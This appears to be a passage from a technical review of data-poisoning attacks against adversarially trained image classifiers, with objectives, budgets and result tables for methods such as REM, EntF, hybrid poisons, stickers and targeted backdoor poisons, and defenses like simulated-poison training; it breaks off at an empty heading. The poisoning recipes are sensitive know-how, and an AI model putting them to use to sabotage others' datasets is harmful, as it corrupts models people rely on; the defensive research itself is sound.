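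A victim that achieves a low adversarial loss at radius 2ε on the poisoned images therefore also has a low adversarial loss at radius ε on the clean ones. Tao and colleagues say this is enough to "ensure" robustness, but as with the bound on the clean loss, the victim may be unable to achieve a low loss on the poisoned images. Suppose the toy poisoner has a budget of 0.4 and uses it to lower the robust feature's mean to 0.6. A victim that trains at radius 0.8 then has no usable feature and can do no better than chance, although a classifier that used the robust feature would have 73% robust accuracy at radius 0.4. The inequality still holds, but the victim's loss on the poisoned images is too high for it to guarantee robustness.

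### A slightly robust surrogate

Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on clean images for ten epochs at radius 2/255. They then froze it and ran 100 steps of PGD on each training image to lower the loss on its true label, within a poison budget of 8/255. Of the surrogate radii they tried, 2/255 reduced the victim's robustness the most.

The toy model explains why the surrogate shouldn't be too robust. A surrogate trained at radius 0.1 or more gives the weak features no weight, so the poisoner has no reason to strengthen them. The model doesn't explain why a standard surrogate did worse, because a standard learner in it uses every weak feature. Tao and colleagues note that even the weak features in their model withstand a shift smaller than η, which prompted them to try slightly robust surrogates. A standard deep network may also rely on patterns too fragile, or too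 specific to that network, for a robust victim to learn. That would fit Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust networks share more features with other networks.

Lowering the loss on the true label isn't enough by itself to reduce a victim's robust accuracy. Ordinary error-minimizing noise also lowers that loss, with the same budget, but a victim adversarially trained on it at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 47.25%, compared with 46.99% after training on clean data. The surrogate used to make this noise is trained by standard methods and only on noisy images, so it may never learn the weak features of clean ones. Either the standard training or the lack of clean images could explain the result.

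### Effects on robust victims

The victims were ResNet-18s, adversarially trained at 8/255 on fully poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, their natural accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, while their robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. The older poisons in the comparison, including L2C and the neural tangent attack, left robust accuracy between 44.79% and 47.25%.

Tao and colleagues also used the slightly robust surrogate to make ordinary adversarial poisons, which push images away from their true class. This changes only the direction of the perturbation. The table gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

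| Dataset | Clean data | Away from the true class | Towards the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95 / 50.50 | 87.50 / 42.48 | 96.06 / 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 / 24.30 | 52.14 / 22.71 | 62.22 / 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 / 18.54 | 49.52 / 16.83 | 55.92 / 12.53 |

Poisons that strengthened the true class reduced robustness more than poisons in the opposite direction on every dataset. The opposite direction is harmless in the Gaussian model, but here it also reduced robustness, lowering robust accuracy on SVHN by eight points.

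Perturbations from the ResNet-18 surrogate transferred well to five other architectures, lowering their robust accuracy by 12 to 14 points under 20-step PGD and raising their natural accuracy by 3 to 10 points. One of the five was DenseNet-121, whose natural accuracy had been hard to reduce with REM noise from a ResNet-18. Strengthened class features may transfer more easily because every architecture can use them to some extent.

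Poisons that strengthen non-robust features lowered a standard victim's accuracy only from 94.23% to 75.92%, whereas Fowl and colleagues' poisons lowered it to 8.60% in the same test. Tao and colleagues suggest that Fowl and colleagues failed with a robust surrogate mainly because they pushed images away from their class. But that failure was in lowering the natural accuracy of standard victims, and the ResNet-18 in the original test scored 81.79%, so strengthening is only slightly better for the poisoner by that measure.

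The attack also gets weaker when some of the data is clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the victim's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.66%, compared with 37.61% when all of it was poisoned and 50.63% when none was. Training on the clean 20% alone gave a robust accuracy of only 37.99%. Natural accuracy was 88.30% after training on the mixed set and 70.99% after training on the clean part alone. Anyone who scrapes these images therefore gets higher robust and natural accuracy by including the poisoned ones. This makes the method no use for protecting one person's photographs, though it may be useful for sabotaging a whole dataset.

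### Larger radii in practice

Raising the victim's training radius from 8/255 to 14/255 restored its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 48.63%, slightly above the 46.99% of a victim trained at 8/255 on clean data. Natural accuracy at the larger radius was 80.00%. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, were also vulnerable at 8/255. TRADES did best at a radius of 12/255, with a robust accuracy of 47.83%, and MART did best at 14/255, with 47.67%. Tao and colleagues recommend a training radius of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget, below the factor of two in their general theorem.

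A natural accuracy of 80% is surprisingly high for a radius of 14/255. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) found that victims trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had natural accuracies of about 72% at 12/255 and 62% at 16/255. The poison probably offsets part of the larger radius, as it does in the toy model, so the victim still uses some of the strengthened features.

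Held-out poisoned images are again a poor guide to the right radius, because they contain the same strengthened features. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation. It bounds the difference between a victim's adversarial loss on its training set and on new data from the same distribution. For nonconvex losses, the bound depends partly on the trained network's adversarial loss on that distribution. Poisoning can lower this loss, which would explain why the difference shrinks on poisoned data even though the victim becomes less robust on clean data.

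Wang, Liu and Gao also suggest that the attacks work by adding easily learned features that clean images lack. This is hard to reconcile with the gain in natural accuracy, because features absent from clean test images couldn't improve accuracy on them.

### Are the strengthened features really non-robust?

Tao and colleagues checked their explanation with the relabeling test of Ilyas and colleagues. They made the relabeled images using two adversarially trained networks, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and one on poisoned images. They chose the target classes at random.

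A new classifier trained on the relabeled images scored 27.46% on ordinary test images when the perturbations came from the network trained on clean data, and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned network. Ilyas and colleagues obtained 63.3% with a standard network, so in this respect the poisoned network resembles one that was never adversarially trained.

Random target classes weaken the test because they let traces of robust features through. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy of one classifier trained on images with random targets to these traces. Leakage might explain much of the 27.46%, but probably not the difference, because a network trained on clean data should leak robust features at least as readily as the poisoned one. A more serious problem is that the poisoned network is easier to fool. More of its perturbed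 images probably reached their target class, which would raise the score even if both networks used the same kinds of features. A consistent target mapping would have made the test stricter, and matching the two attacks' success rates would have removed the advantage of the network that is easier to fool.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. It proposes that a feature is useful only if it gives good representations under several ways of learning, including learning without labels. The poison works either way, because its victim learns from labeled images, where non-robust features do predict the label.

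### Robust accuracy under REM

Fu and colleagues measured only natural accuracy for REM. Tao and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and trained victims at a radius of 8/255. Natural accuracy was 85.63%, above the 82.17% for clean data, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 33.09%. Doubling the victim's radius from 4/255 to 8/255 therefore restores its natural accuracy but not its robustness.

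For this comparison, Tao and colleagues added averaging over random transformations to their own method, which reduced robust accuracy to 32.79%. They call their method "reliably more effective" than REM, but the gap of 0.3 points is smaller than the variation between runs, and REM did slightly better under two of the five attacks. Their method is much faster, taking 36 minutes to poison CIFAR-10 compared with 22.5 hours for REM.

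REM may partly work by strengthening weak features too, since its surrogate learns a good deal about the real classes.

Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results for REM and compared it with a visible sticker. Each table cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in percent. Robust accuracy is measured by PGD at the victim's training radius.

| Victim's radius | Clean data | REM, 8/255 | Sticker |
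|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.78 / 67.22 | 51.42 / 31.93 | 70.30 / 50.58 |
| 8/255 | 81.45 / 50.47 | 83.68 / 37.92 | 63.69 / 38.39 |
| 12/255 | 72.26 / 40.03 | 74.08 / 36.97 | 66.02 / 36.61 |
| 16/255 | 62.01 / 32.68 | 63.58 / 31.82 | 60.40 / 32.04 |

On CIFAR-100, REM lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points at a radius of 8/255, so the effect varies between datasets.

These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training. In some runs the victim's accuracy collapsed later, and Zhang and colleagues warn that final accuracies would exaggerate the poison's strength, because whoever trains the victim can stop early. They would need clean validation images to choose when to stop.

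### Stickers and single targets

The sticker is a square in the upper left corner of each image, covering 3% of it. The poisoner makes it like error-minimizing noise, with a standard surrogate, but may change the pixels in the square by any amount. A victim's inner maximization can change each pixel by at most its training radius, which is too little to erase the pattern. At 8/255, the sticker lowers natural accuracy by almost 18 points, even though the surrogate is not robust. Training this surrogate took half an hour, compared with 32.4 hours for REM. However, the sticker is easy to see, and a victim who notices it could paint over that corner before training.

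Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that makes a robust victim misclassify one chosen test image and leaves its other predictions almost unchanged. They adapted Witches' Brew, a 2021 method by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that perturbs some training images so that learning from them changes the network in the same way as learning the wrong label for the target. The adapted attack uses an adversarially trained surrogate and solves

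$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ D\big(\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),\ \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_t),y_t)\big)-\lambda L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y).$$

Here $x_t$ is the target image, $y_t$ is the wrong label, and $D$ measures how far two gradients differ in direction. The last term raises the loss at the poisoned image. This is meant to keep the victim's own attack from raising the loss much further, so that the victim trains on an image close to the one the poisoner made.

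The surrogate and victims were adversarially trained at 2/255, and the poison budget was 16/255. With 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials against ResNet-18 victims, while the original Witches' Brew never succeeded. With 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet poisoned, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of trials and the original in 32.5%. Against standard CIFAR-10 victims, the original method did better, succeeding in 95% of trials compared with 40% for the robust surrogate. Each surrogate therefore worked better against victims trained the same way.

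Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust victims with more classes are easier to poison, but their comparison doesn't hold the attack constant. All the poisoned images come from one class. In a dataset with 200 equal classes, poisoning 0.5% of the images poisons an entire class, while poisoning 4% of CIFAR-10 poisons two fifths of one.

The attack also works in fewer settings than these rates suggest. It never succeeded on the unperturbed target when the victim was a VGG-11 instead of a ResNet-18. In a test with a single training set in which 1% of the images were poisoned, it failed in all eight runs after 40 epochs of training and succeeded in all eight after 80. By then the victims were overfitting, and their robust accuracy on test images had begun to fall.

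### What remains of the robust-feature rule

Poisons that strengthen non-robust features can lower a robust victim's robust accuracy, so the claim made for ADVIN, that only robust features can harm a robust victim, does not hold for this measure. The surrogate doesn't have to be as robust as the victim, since the best one was much less robust.

A weaker rule holds for linear features. By the formula used for ADVIN, a victim keeps using a feature if ρ plus the poison budget exceeds the training radius, where ρ is the feature's agreement with the label in clean images. When ρ is positive, a budget equal to the radius is enough, but the feature also helps the victim classify clean images, which is why natural accuracy rises.

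To mislead the victim on clean images, the poisoner would have to plant a pattern that is meaningless in those images or points to the wrong class. Then ρ is zero or negative, and a linear victim ignores the pattern unless the poisoner's budget exceeds the victim's training radius. The sticker avoids this limit by making very large changes to a few pixels.

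## Poisons no larger than the victim's training radius

If the victim's training radius is at least as large as the poison budget, the region it searches around each poisoned image includes the clean image. Many researchers concluded that such a victim was safe from poisoning, and Li and colleagues call this the field's traditional consensus. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) write that Tao and colleagues proved that unlearnable attacks fail under this condition.

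*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* showed that poisons with a budget equal to the victim's training radius can lower its robust accuracy by strengthening a class's own features. Such poisons can also lower natural accuracy. In 2023, Rui Wen and colleagues used them to reduce a robust victim's natural accuracy by 13 points.

### The inequality behind the belief

Fu and colleagues give a short argument for the belief. For any network, image and label,

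$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le r}L(f_\theta(x+\delta+\eta),y)\ \ge\ L(f_\theta(x),y)\qquad\text{if }\varepsilon\le r.$$

For any poison $\delta$ no larger than the victim's training radius, the adversary can choose $\eta=-\delta$ and restore the clean image, so the maximum loss is at least the clean loss. Fu and colleagues conclude that noise this small can't suppress anything a network could learn from the data, even under standard training. In their method, $r$ is the surrogate's radius.

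The upper bound that Tao and colleagues proved for the victim rests on the same step. Fu and colleagues use that step as a limit on a poisoner who wants the loss to be low, while Tao and colleagues use it as a guarantee for a victim who achieves a low loss. Neither result covers a poisoner who keeps the victim's loss high.

The inequality also compares two losses of the same network, whereas a poison affects which network training produces. And it compares the poisoned loss with the clean loss without an attack, which is lower than the loss a robust victim would face on clean data. In a linear model, this gap lets strengthening poisons cancel the effect of adversarial training without violating the inequality.

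The upper bound still allows a poison to do substantial damage. In terms of errors rather than loss, it guarantees that the victim's natural accuracy on clean images is at least its robust accuracy on the poisoned ones. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, so even without poison the bound would have guaranteed only 45.8%. A poison could lower such a network's natural accuracy by about 40 points without contradicting the theorem.

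If the poison budget is no larger than the training radius, a victim that correctly classifies every point within that radius of the poisoned images also classifies the clean images correctly. This rules out a pure shortcut, because the victim can't classify the clean images correctly by relying on a planted pattern that they lack. To lower natural accuracy substantially, a poisoner therefore has to make the regions around the poisoned images hard to classify.

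### How much larger a shortcut's budget must be

Zhu, Yu and Gao looked for the budget at which a shortcut can survive adversarial training. They define the adversarial training set as all points within $r$ of any poisoned training image, each with that image's label. If a linear classifier can separate this set by class, they expect adversarial training to fail, because networks tend to learn nearly linear functions early in training. This last step is based on empirical observation and is not part of their proofs.

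Their first criterion concerns $N$ images with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, in $C$ classes. Suppose that

$$e^{-dr^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2NC}.$$

When the theorem's condition holds for a training radius $r$, some poison with a budget of at most $4r$, using one pattern per class, makes the adversarial training set linearly separable. Zhu, Yu and Gao use this to explain why adversarial training at 2/255 fails against noise of 8/255, but the theorem doesn't apply to that experiment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, in ten classes, so the right-hand side of the condition is one in a million. The condition then requires a training radius of at least about 48/255 and allows a poison budget of about 193/255, which would nearly destroy the photographs.

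The second criterion is more useful because it adds the two budgets instead of multiplying one of them. If a poison of size $\varepsilon_0$ makes the training images linearly separable, a budget of $r+\varepsilon_0$ is enough to do the same for the adversarial training set at radius $r$.

The proof is short when each class $k$ has a pattern $s_k$ of plus and minus ones and the classifier scores the class by $s_k\cdot x$. The poisoner adds $(\varepsilon_0+r)s_y$ to an image of class $y$. If $s_y$ and $s_k$ differ in $h$ places, the extra $r s_y$ raises the score of $y$ relative to $k$ by $2rh$, and the victim's adversary can lower it by at most $r\|s_y-s_k\|_1$, which is also $2rh$. The two cancel, so the classifier still separates the classes as well as it did with $\varepsilon_0$ alone.

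Zhu, Yu and Gao prove that an $\varepsilon_0$ of order $\sqrt{\log(NC)/d}$ suffices. When they added random class patterns of 8/255 to CIFAR-10, a linear classifier made from the patterns misclassified only 37 of the 50,000 images. Optimized noise can be smaller. A linear classifier fitted 46.53% of the clean images, 93.15% with error-minimizing noise of 2/255, and 99.87% with noise of 4/255.

They also argue that a very small poison can't make the data separable. They assume a linear classifier whose absolute weights for each class add up to at most $B$, and a hinge loss, which penalizes each wrong class whose score comes too close to that of the correct one. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ then changes the difference between two scores by at most $2B\varepsilon$. With $C$ classes, it can lower the loss on an image by at most $2B(C-1)\varepsilon$, which may not be enough to separate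 the classes.

This doesn't give the victim a guarantee, though, because a poison can work without making the data separable. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a linear classifier fitted only 78.49% of the images perturbed with robust error-minimizing noise (REM), even at the full budget of 8/255.

To test their criteria, they trained robust victims on error-minimizing noise of 8/255 without data augmentation. The table gives the victims' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

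| Victim's radius | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 10.09 |
| 2/255 | 10.13 |
| 3/255 | 18.64 |
| 4/255 | 69.92 |
| 6/255 | 76.53 |
| 8/255 | 72.13 |
| 16/255 | 61.70 |

Separability alone doesn't explain these results. At a victim radius of 4/255, the poison budget exceeds the radius by 4/255, which is enough for almost perfect separation, but the victim still reached 69.92%. The second criterion shows only that some poison of this size makes the adversarial training set separable, and ordinary error-minimizing noise apparently doesn't.

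At radius 2/255, the victim here, trained without augmentation, reached 10.13%, while Fu and colleagues' victim, trained with random crops and flips, reached 71.43% on the same kind of noise. The two groups made their noise separately, but the gap is large enough to suggest that random shifts account for a good part of the protection usually credited to adversarial training.

### Making classes share features

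The entangled-features attack, or EntF, uses an approach that the upper bound doesn't rule out. Wen and colleagues introduced it in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, and Wen (2024) describes it in detail in *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*. It adapts an older kind of poisoning in which the attacker changes labels, so that some pictures of dogs are labeled "cat" and some pictures of cats are labeled "dog". An EntF poisoner can't change the labels, so they perturb the images to give different classes similar features.

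The surrogate is a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on clean images at radius 4/255. Let $h(x)$ be the output of its penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. The poisoner averages these outputs over all the clean images $X_y$ in each class to get the class centroid:

$$\mu_y=\frac{1}{|X_y|}\sum_{x\in X_y}h(x).$$

The first version, EntF-push, moves each image as far as possible from the centroid of its own class:

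$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|h(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|_2.$$

EntF-pull moves each image towards the centroid of the nearest other class, $y'$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|h(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|_2.$$

In both cases, the poisoner freezes the surrogate and runs 300 steps of PGD with differentiable augmentation. Two images of the same class can have different nearest classes, so EntF-pull doesn't give each label its own planted pattern. ADVIN's consistent target mapping was meant to give each label such a pattern.

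A linear example shows how such a poison can work at equal budgets. A robust victim uses a feature only if the feature's average agreement with the label is greater than the training radius $r$. The poisoner can lower this agreement from ρ to $\rho-\varepsilon$, so the victim loses every feature with

$$r<\rho\le r+\varepsilon.$$

The poisoner doesn't have to reverse these features. It is enough to weaken a feature until the victim's own adversary can cancel what remains.

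Suppose we add ten features with mean $0.35\cdot y$ to the toy model. A surrogate trained at radius 0.1 uses these and the original robust feature but ignores the hundred weak ones. A poisoner with a budget of 0.2 then lowers the means of the new features to 0.15 and the mean of the original robust feature to 0.8. A victim trained at radius 0.2 can no longer use the new features, and its natural accuracy falls from 92% to 84%. A standard victim's accuracy falls by less than a point, to about 96%, because the victim can still use all the features.

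### Accuracy at equal budgets

The table gives the natural accuracy of ResNet-18 victims trained at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with every image poisoned within a budget of 8/255.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 84.88 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 84.91 |
| Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons | 83.11 |
| ADVIN | 86.76 |
| REM | 84.21 |
| Untargeted adversarial poisons, same robust surrogate as EntF | 72.86 |
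| EntF-pull | 72.99 |
| EntF-push | 71.57 |

EntF-push lowers accuracy by 13.31 points, which the 2023 paper calls seven times better than existing methods. That comparison leaves out untargeted adversarial poisons from the same robust surrogate, which lower accuracy by 12.02 points using Fowl and colleagues' ordinary objective of raising the surrogate's cross-entropy loss. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from combining a robust surrogate with an untargeted attack, rather than from centroids. Wen acknowledges that untargeted poisons also entangle features to some extent, and notes that the studies introducing ADVIN and REM did not use them as a baseline because they seemed weaker against standard victims.

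The centroids make more difference on datasets with more classes.

| Dataset | Clean | Untargeted, robust surrogate | EntF-push |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.88 | 72.86 | 71.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.50 | 50.45 | 47.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.95 | 45.47 | 41.32 |

A consistent target mapping helped ADVIN at a budget of 32/255 but may weaken the attack here, because a victim whose training radius equals the poison budget can remove the pattern that the mapping adds. Perturbations that vary within a class instead blur the boundaries between classes. But ADVIN also trains its surrogate on wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mapping.

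The result doesn't violate the upper bound, because, according to Wen, entangled features keep the victim's adversarial loss high. Wen plotted this loss over 100 epochs of training on clean and on poisoned images, and took the difference between the curves as confirmation.

A victim would score about as low if it discarded 83% of the clean training set, leaving 8,500 images. This comparison overstates the damage, because CIFAR-10 accuracy falls slowly as the dataset shrinks. A robust victim trained on a fifth of the clean images still scores 73.23%. A classifier with 71.57% accuracy on ten classes may still be useful to whoever scraped the data.

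Fang and colleagues criticize the approach on similar grounds, arguing that constraining features alone protects data poorly. The results for a victim trained at 4/255 support this criticism. With a poison budget of 8/255, EntF leaves the victim with 75.39% accuracy, compared with 48.16% under REM and 23.12% under Fang and colleagues' own noise. But when the victim is trained at 8/255, EntF does far more damage than REM, which has almost no effect on natural accuracy. Wen's chapter on the attack doesn't address the criticism.

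### Larger radii and mixed data

Unlike REM, EntF still lowers natural accuracy considerably when the victim trains at a larger radius, as the table of CIFAR-10 accuracies shows.

| Poison budget | Victim at 4/255 | Victim at 8/255 | Victim at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 90.31 | 84.88 | 73.78 |
| 4/255 | 84.37 | 79.25 | 69.35 |
| 8/255 | 75.39 | 71.57 | 63.73 |
| 16/255 | 50.27 | 60.29 | 53.03 |

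With a poison budget of 8/255, the victim still loses 10 points at a radius of 16/255, twice the budget. One explanation, from the linear rule, is that increasing $r$ shifts the range of features the poisoner can disable ($r$ to $r+\varepsilon$) without narrowing it. The larger radius also lowers the victim's accuracy even without poisoning, so the smallest of these three radii is the best for this budget.

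EntF also reduced the accuracy of victims trained with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training. Early stopping isn't a reliable defense either. With most poisons, a standard victim's accuracy peaks in the first few epochs and then falls, but robust victims of EntF improved steadily throughout training and still ended up less accurate than victims trained on clean data.

In another experiment, Wen poisoned only part of CIFAR-10 and compared a victim trained on the mixed set with one trained on the clean part alone. The poison budget and the training radius were both 8/255.

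| Share poisoned | Clean part only | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.66 | 81.41 |
| 40% | 81.82 | 78.67 |
| 60% | 79.16 | 75.84 |
| 80% | 73.23 | 73.56 |

When up to 60% of the images are poisoned, including the poisoned images makes the victim two to three points less accurate than leaving them out. This protects a person's photographs better than REM did, since a victim trained at 4/255 could still learn from REM's protected images. The poisoner also doesn't need the whole dataset to compute the centroids, since using only the images to be poisoned changed the results by less than half a point.

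The noise transfers well to other architectures, which each lost 11 to 14 points. DenseNet-121 fell from 87.22% to 74.35%, whereas REM noise from the same surrogate architecture often had little effect on it. An attack that weakens features already in the images may depend less on the architecture than one that has to plant a new pattern, since most robust networks probably rely on similar visible features.

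### Adaptive defenses

A victim who knows about the attack could remove training images that lie close to images of another class in feature space. Wen tried removing different proportions, and the best accuracy was 72.43%, less than a point higher than with no filtering. A victim who also knows the exact EntF-push objective can try to reverse the attack by moving each image towards the centroid of its own class. That raised accuracy to 75.32%, still almost ten points below the clean result. Doing this with a network trained on CIFAR-100 gave only 72.97%.

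Wen assumes the victim has no robust network trained on the clean data, because a victim with one could use it directly and wouldn't need the poisoned images. The assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10, but a real victim might have access to a large general-purpose network with better features than a CIFAR-100 classifier.

The victim can also change the inner maximization in its adversarial training to push images away from their class centroids instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. This gave 86.84% accuracy on clean data but only 72.99% on the poisoned data. Wen suspects the centroids are not meaningful early in training, before the network has learned good features. Adding augmentations such as random noise, JPEG compression or erased patches to ordinary adversarial training left accuracy between 68.67% and 71.88%.

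All of these defenses start from adversarial training or try to repair the images before it. A simpler response is to stop training adversarially. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's tests of EntF, adversarial training lowered the victim's accuracy from 83.10% with no defense to 73.61%, while stronger random augmentation without adversarial training raised it to 90.84%.

The 83.10% is close to the 81.79% that a standard ResNet-18 reached on Fowl and colleagues' poisons from a robust surrogate. They tested those poisons only on standard victims, but Wen's results suggest that robust victims would have lost considerably more relative to their accuracy on clean data if the attack was untargeted.

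### One poison for standard and robust victims

Wen varied the surrogate's training radius from 0 to 8/255 to see how its robustness affects each kind of victim. As the radius increased, EntF became steadily more effective against robust victims and less effective against standard ones. Poisons from a standard surrogate could reduce a standard victim's accuracy to chance. The perturbations in these poisons looked like noise, while those from more robust surrogates followed the shapes in the images.

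Wen concludes that a poisoner must modify robust features to harm robust victims and non-robust features to harm standard ones. This conclusion fits both the experiments and the linear rule when comparing natural accuracy at equal budgets, but it doesn't extend to robust accuracy. It also doesn't mean that the surrogate needs the same radius as the victim, since EntF worked well against robust victims with any surrogate radius between 2/255 and 8/255.

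A poisoner who doesn't know how the victim will train can attack both kinds of features at once. Wen's hybrid poison pushes each image away from its class centroid in one standard surrogate and two robust ones:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|h_0(x+\delta)-\mu_{y,0}\|_2+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\lambda_i\,\|h_i(x+\delta)-\mu_{y,i}\|_2.$$

Here $h_0$ and $\mu_{y,0}$ are the features and centroids of the standard surrogate, $h_1$ and $h_2$ come from surrogates trained at 2/255 and 4/255, and the weights $\lambda_i$ balance the terms. A simpler version makes one perturbation with a standard surrogate and another with a robust one, then averages them. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 victims, with a poison budget of 8/255 in both cases.

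| Victim's radius | Clean data | Averaged perturbations | Joint optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.59 | 22.86 | 11.89 |
| 4/255 | 90.31 | 82.30 | 76.55 |
| 8/255 | 84.88 | 77.19 | 74.30 |
| 16/255 | 73.78 | 66.70 | 65.75 |

Joint optimization is surprisingly effective against both kinds of victim. Robust victims score only one to three points higher than under EntF-push, and standard victims fall almost to chance. This may be partly because the budget limits each pixel separately rather than the total change. In the toy model, the robust and weak features are separate coordinates, so the poisoner can shift both by the full budget at once. In an image, these features share pixels and sometimes require opposite changes. Averaging then cancels part of both perturbations, while joint optimization can search for a better compromise.

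Wen compares poisons by the best accuracy a victim could reach at any of the four radii in the table. The hybrid poison limits this accuracy to 76.55%, compared with 85.76% for REM, 88.98% for Fowl and colleagues' poisons and 90.47% for error-minimizing noise. A hybrid made with the cross-entropy loss gives 82.74%, so combining surrogates helps even without centroids.

The REM figure looks odd because it comes from a victim trained at 16/255, where clean data gave only 73.78%. Zhang and colleagues measured 63.58% for REM at that radius. But Wen's REM victim at 8/255 scored 84.21%, so the hybrid poison would still be well ahead without the odd result.

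A more important gap is that Wen tested no radius between 0 and 4/255. Fu and colleagues found that a victim trained at 1/255 reached 92.16% accuracy on Fowl and colleagues' poisons, three points above the best accuracy in Wen's comparison. The noise from the hybrid's standard surrogate may be just as easy to remove at 1/255, and the least robust of the hybrid's other surrogates was trained at 2/255. A victim trained at 1/255 might therefore do better than 76.55%, so a fair estimate of the hybrid's strength would have to include that radius.

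## Adversarial training against targeted poisons and backdoors

Most of the attacks discussed so far lower accuracy across the whole test set. A targeted poisoner perturbs some training images to make the victim give only one chosen test image a particular wrong label, and leaves that test image unchanged. A backdoor attacker wants the victim to assign a particular class to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small sticker in one corner. In both cases the victim still does well on ordinary test images, so checking its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the attack.

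These attackers also need to control much less of the training data. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned datasets, cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) by buying expired domains that the dataset links to.

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs an image to raise the loss on that image, whereas a targeted poison perturbs some images to change the prediction for another. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2021) therefore introduces a form of adversarial training in which the defender makes its own poisons.

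### One training step

The defender doesn't know which image the poisoner has chosen, so it uses ordinary training images as stand-in targets. For each batch of 128 images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Put each image at random into a poison group, with probability $s=0.75$, or otherwise into a target group. On average, 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
2. Take the most common label in the poison group as the malicious label. Real poisoners also tend to perturb images from the class they want the target to end up in.
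3. Run five steps of a poisoning attack on the poison group, using the current network, so that training on these images would push the targets towards the malicious label.
4. Combine the two groups under their original labels, and update the network to classify all the images correctly.

The attack in step 3 is usually gradient matching, the method from Witches' Brew, which aligns the poisons' loss gradient with the targets' loss gradient under the malicious label. The update in step 4 works against this because it includes the targets with their correct labels.

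The defender takes only five attack steps, far fewer than the real poisoner's 240 in these experiments. But the defender attacks the network it is training, while the poisoner has to rely on a surrogate. In an earlier workshop version, Geiping and colleagues show that ordinary adversarial training is a special case of their method, in which the simulated attack raises each image's own loss.

### Attack success

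Geiping and colleagues tested the defense with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, mostly with a poison budget of 16/255. The Poison Frogs attack moves the poisons towards the target in feature space, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with them. MetaPoison differentiates through a few steps of the victim's training. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives the poisons features like those of images that carry the trigger, without showing the trigger. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. In the last column, the defender simulated gradient matching regardless of the real attack.

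| Attack | What the victim trains | No defense | Defender simulates the same attack | Defender simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | New network | 69.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient matching | New network | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
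| Gradient matching, squared error | Last layer only | 95.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

The defender evidently doesn't need to know the attack in advance. The defense was weakest against Convex Polytope, an older relative of Bullseye Polytope, where it cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 40% of trials. These attacks are still used as benchmarks, and *SAGE* uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its representative targeted attacks.

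Most rows are based on 20 trials, each with a random target and malicious class. An attack that succeeds 14% of the time would fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time, so a result of 0% doesn't mean the attack never works. Results also depend on which targets are chosen. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that the success of gradient matching varied substantially across 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues used the same 20 random draws throughout, which makes their comparisons between defenses fairer.

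The main gradient-matching test poisoned 1% of the training set. As this share increased to 10%, where the poisoner controls every image of one class, attack success against the defended victim rose roughly with the logarithm of the share, but stayed below the success rate without a defense.

### Accuracy and cost

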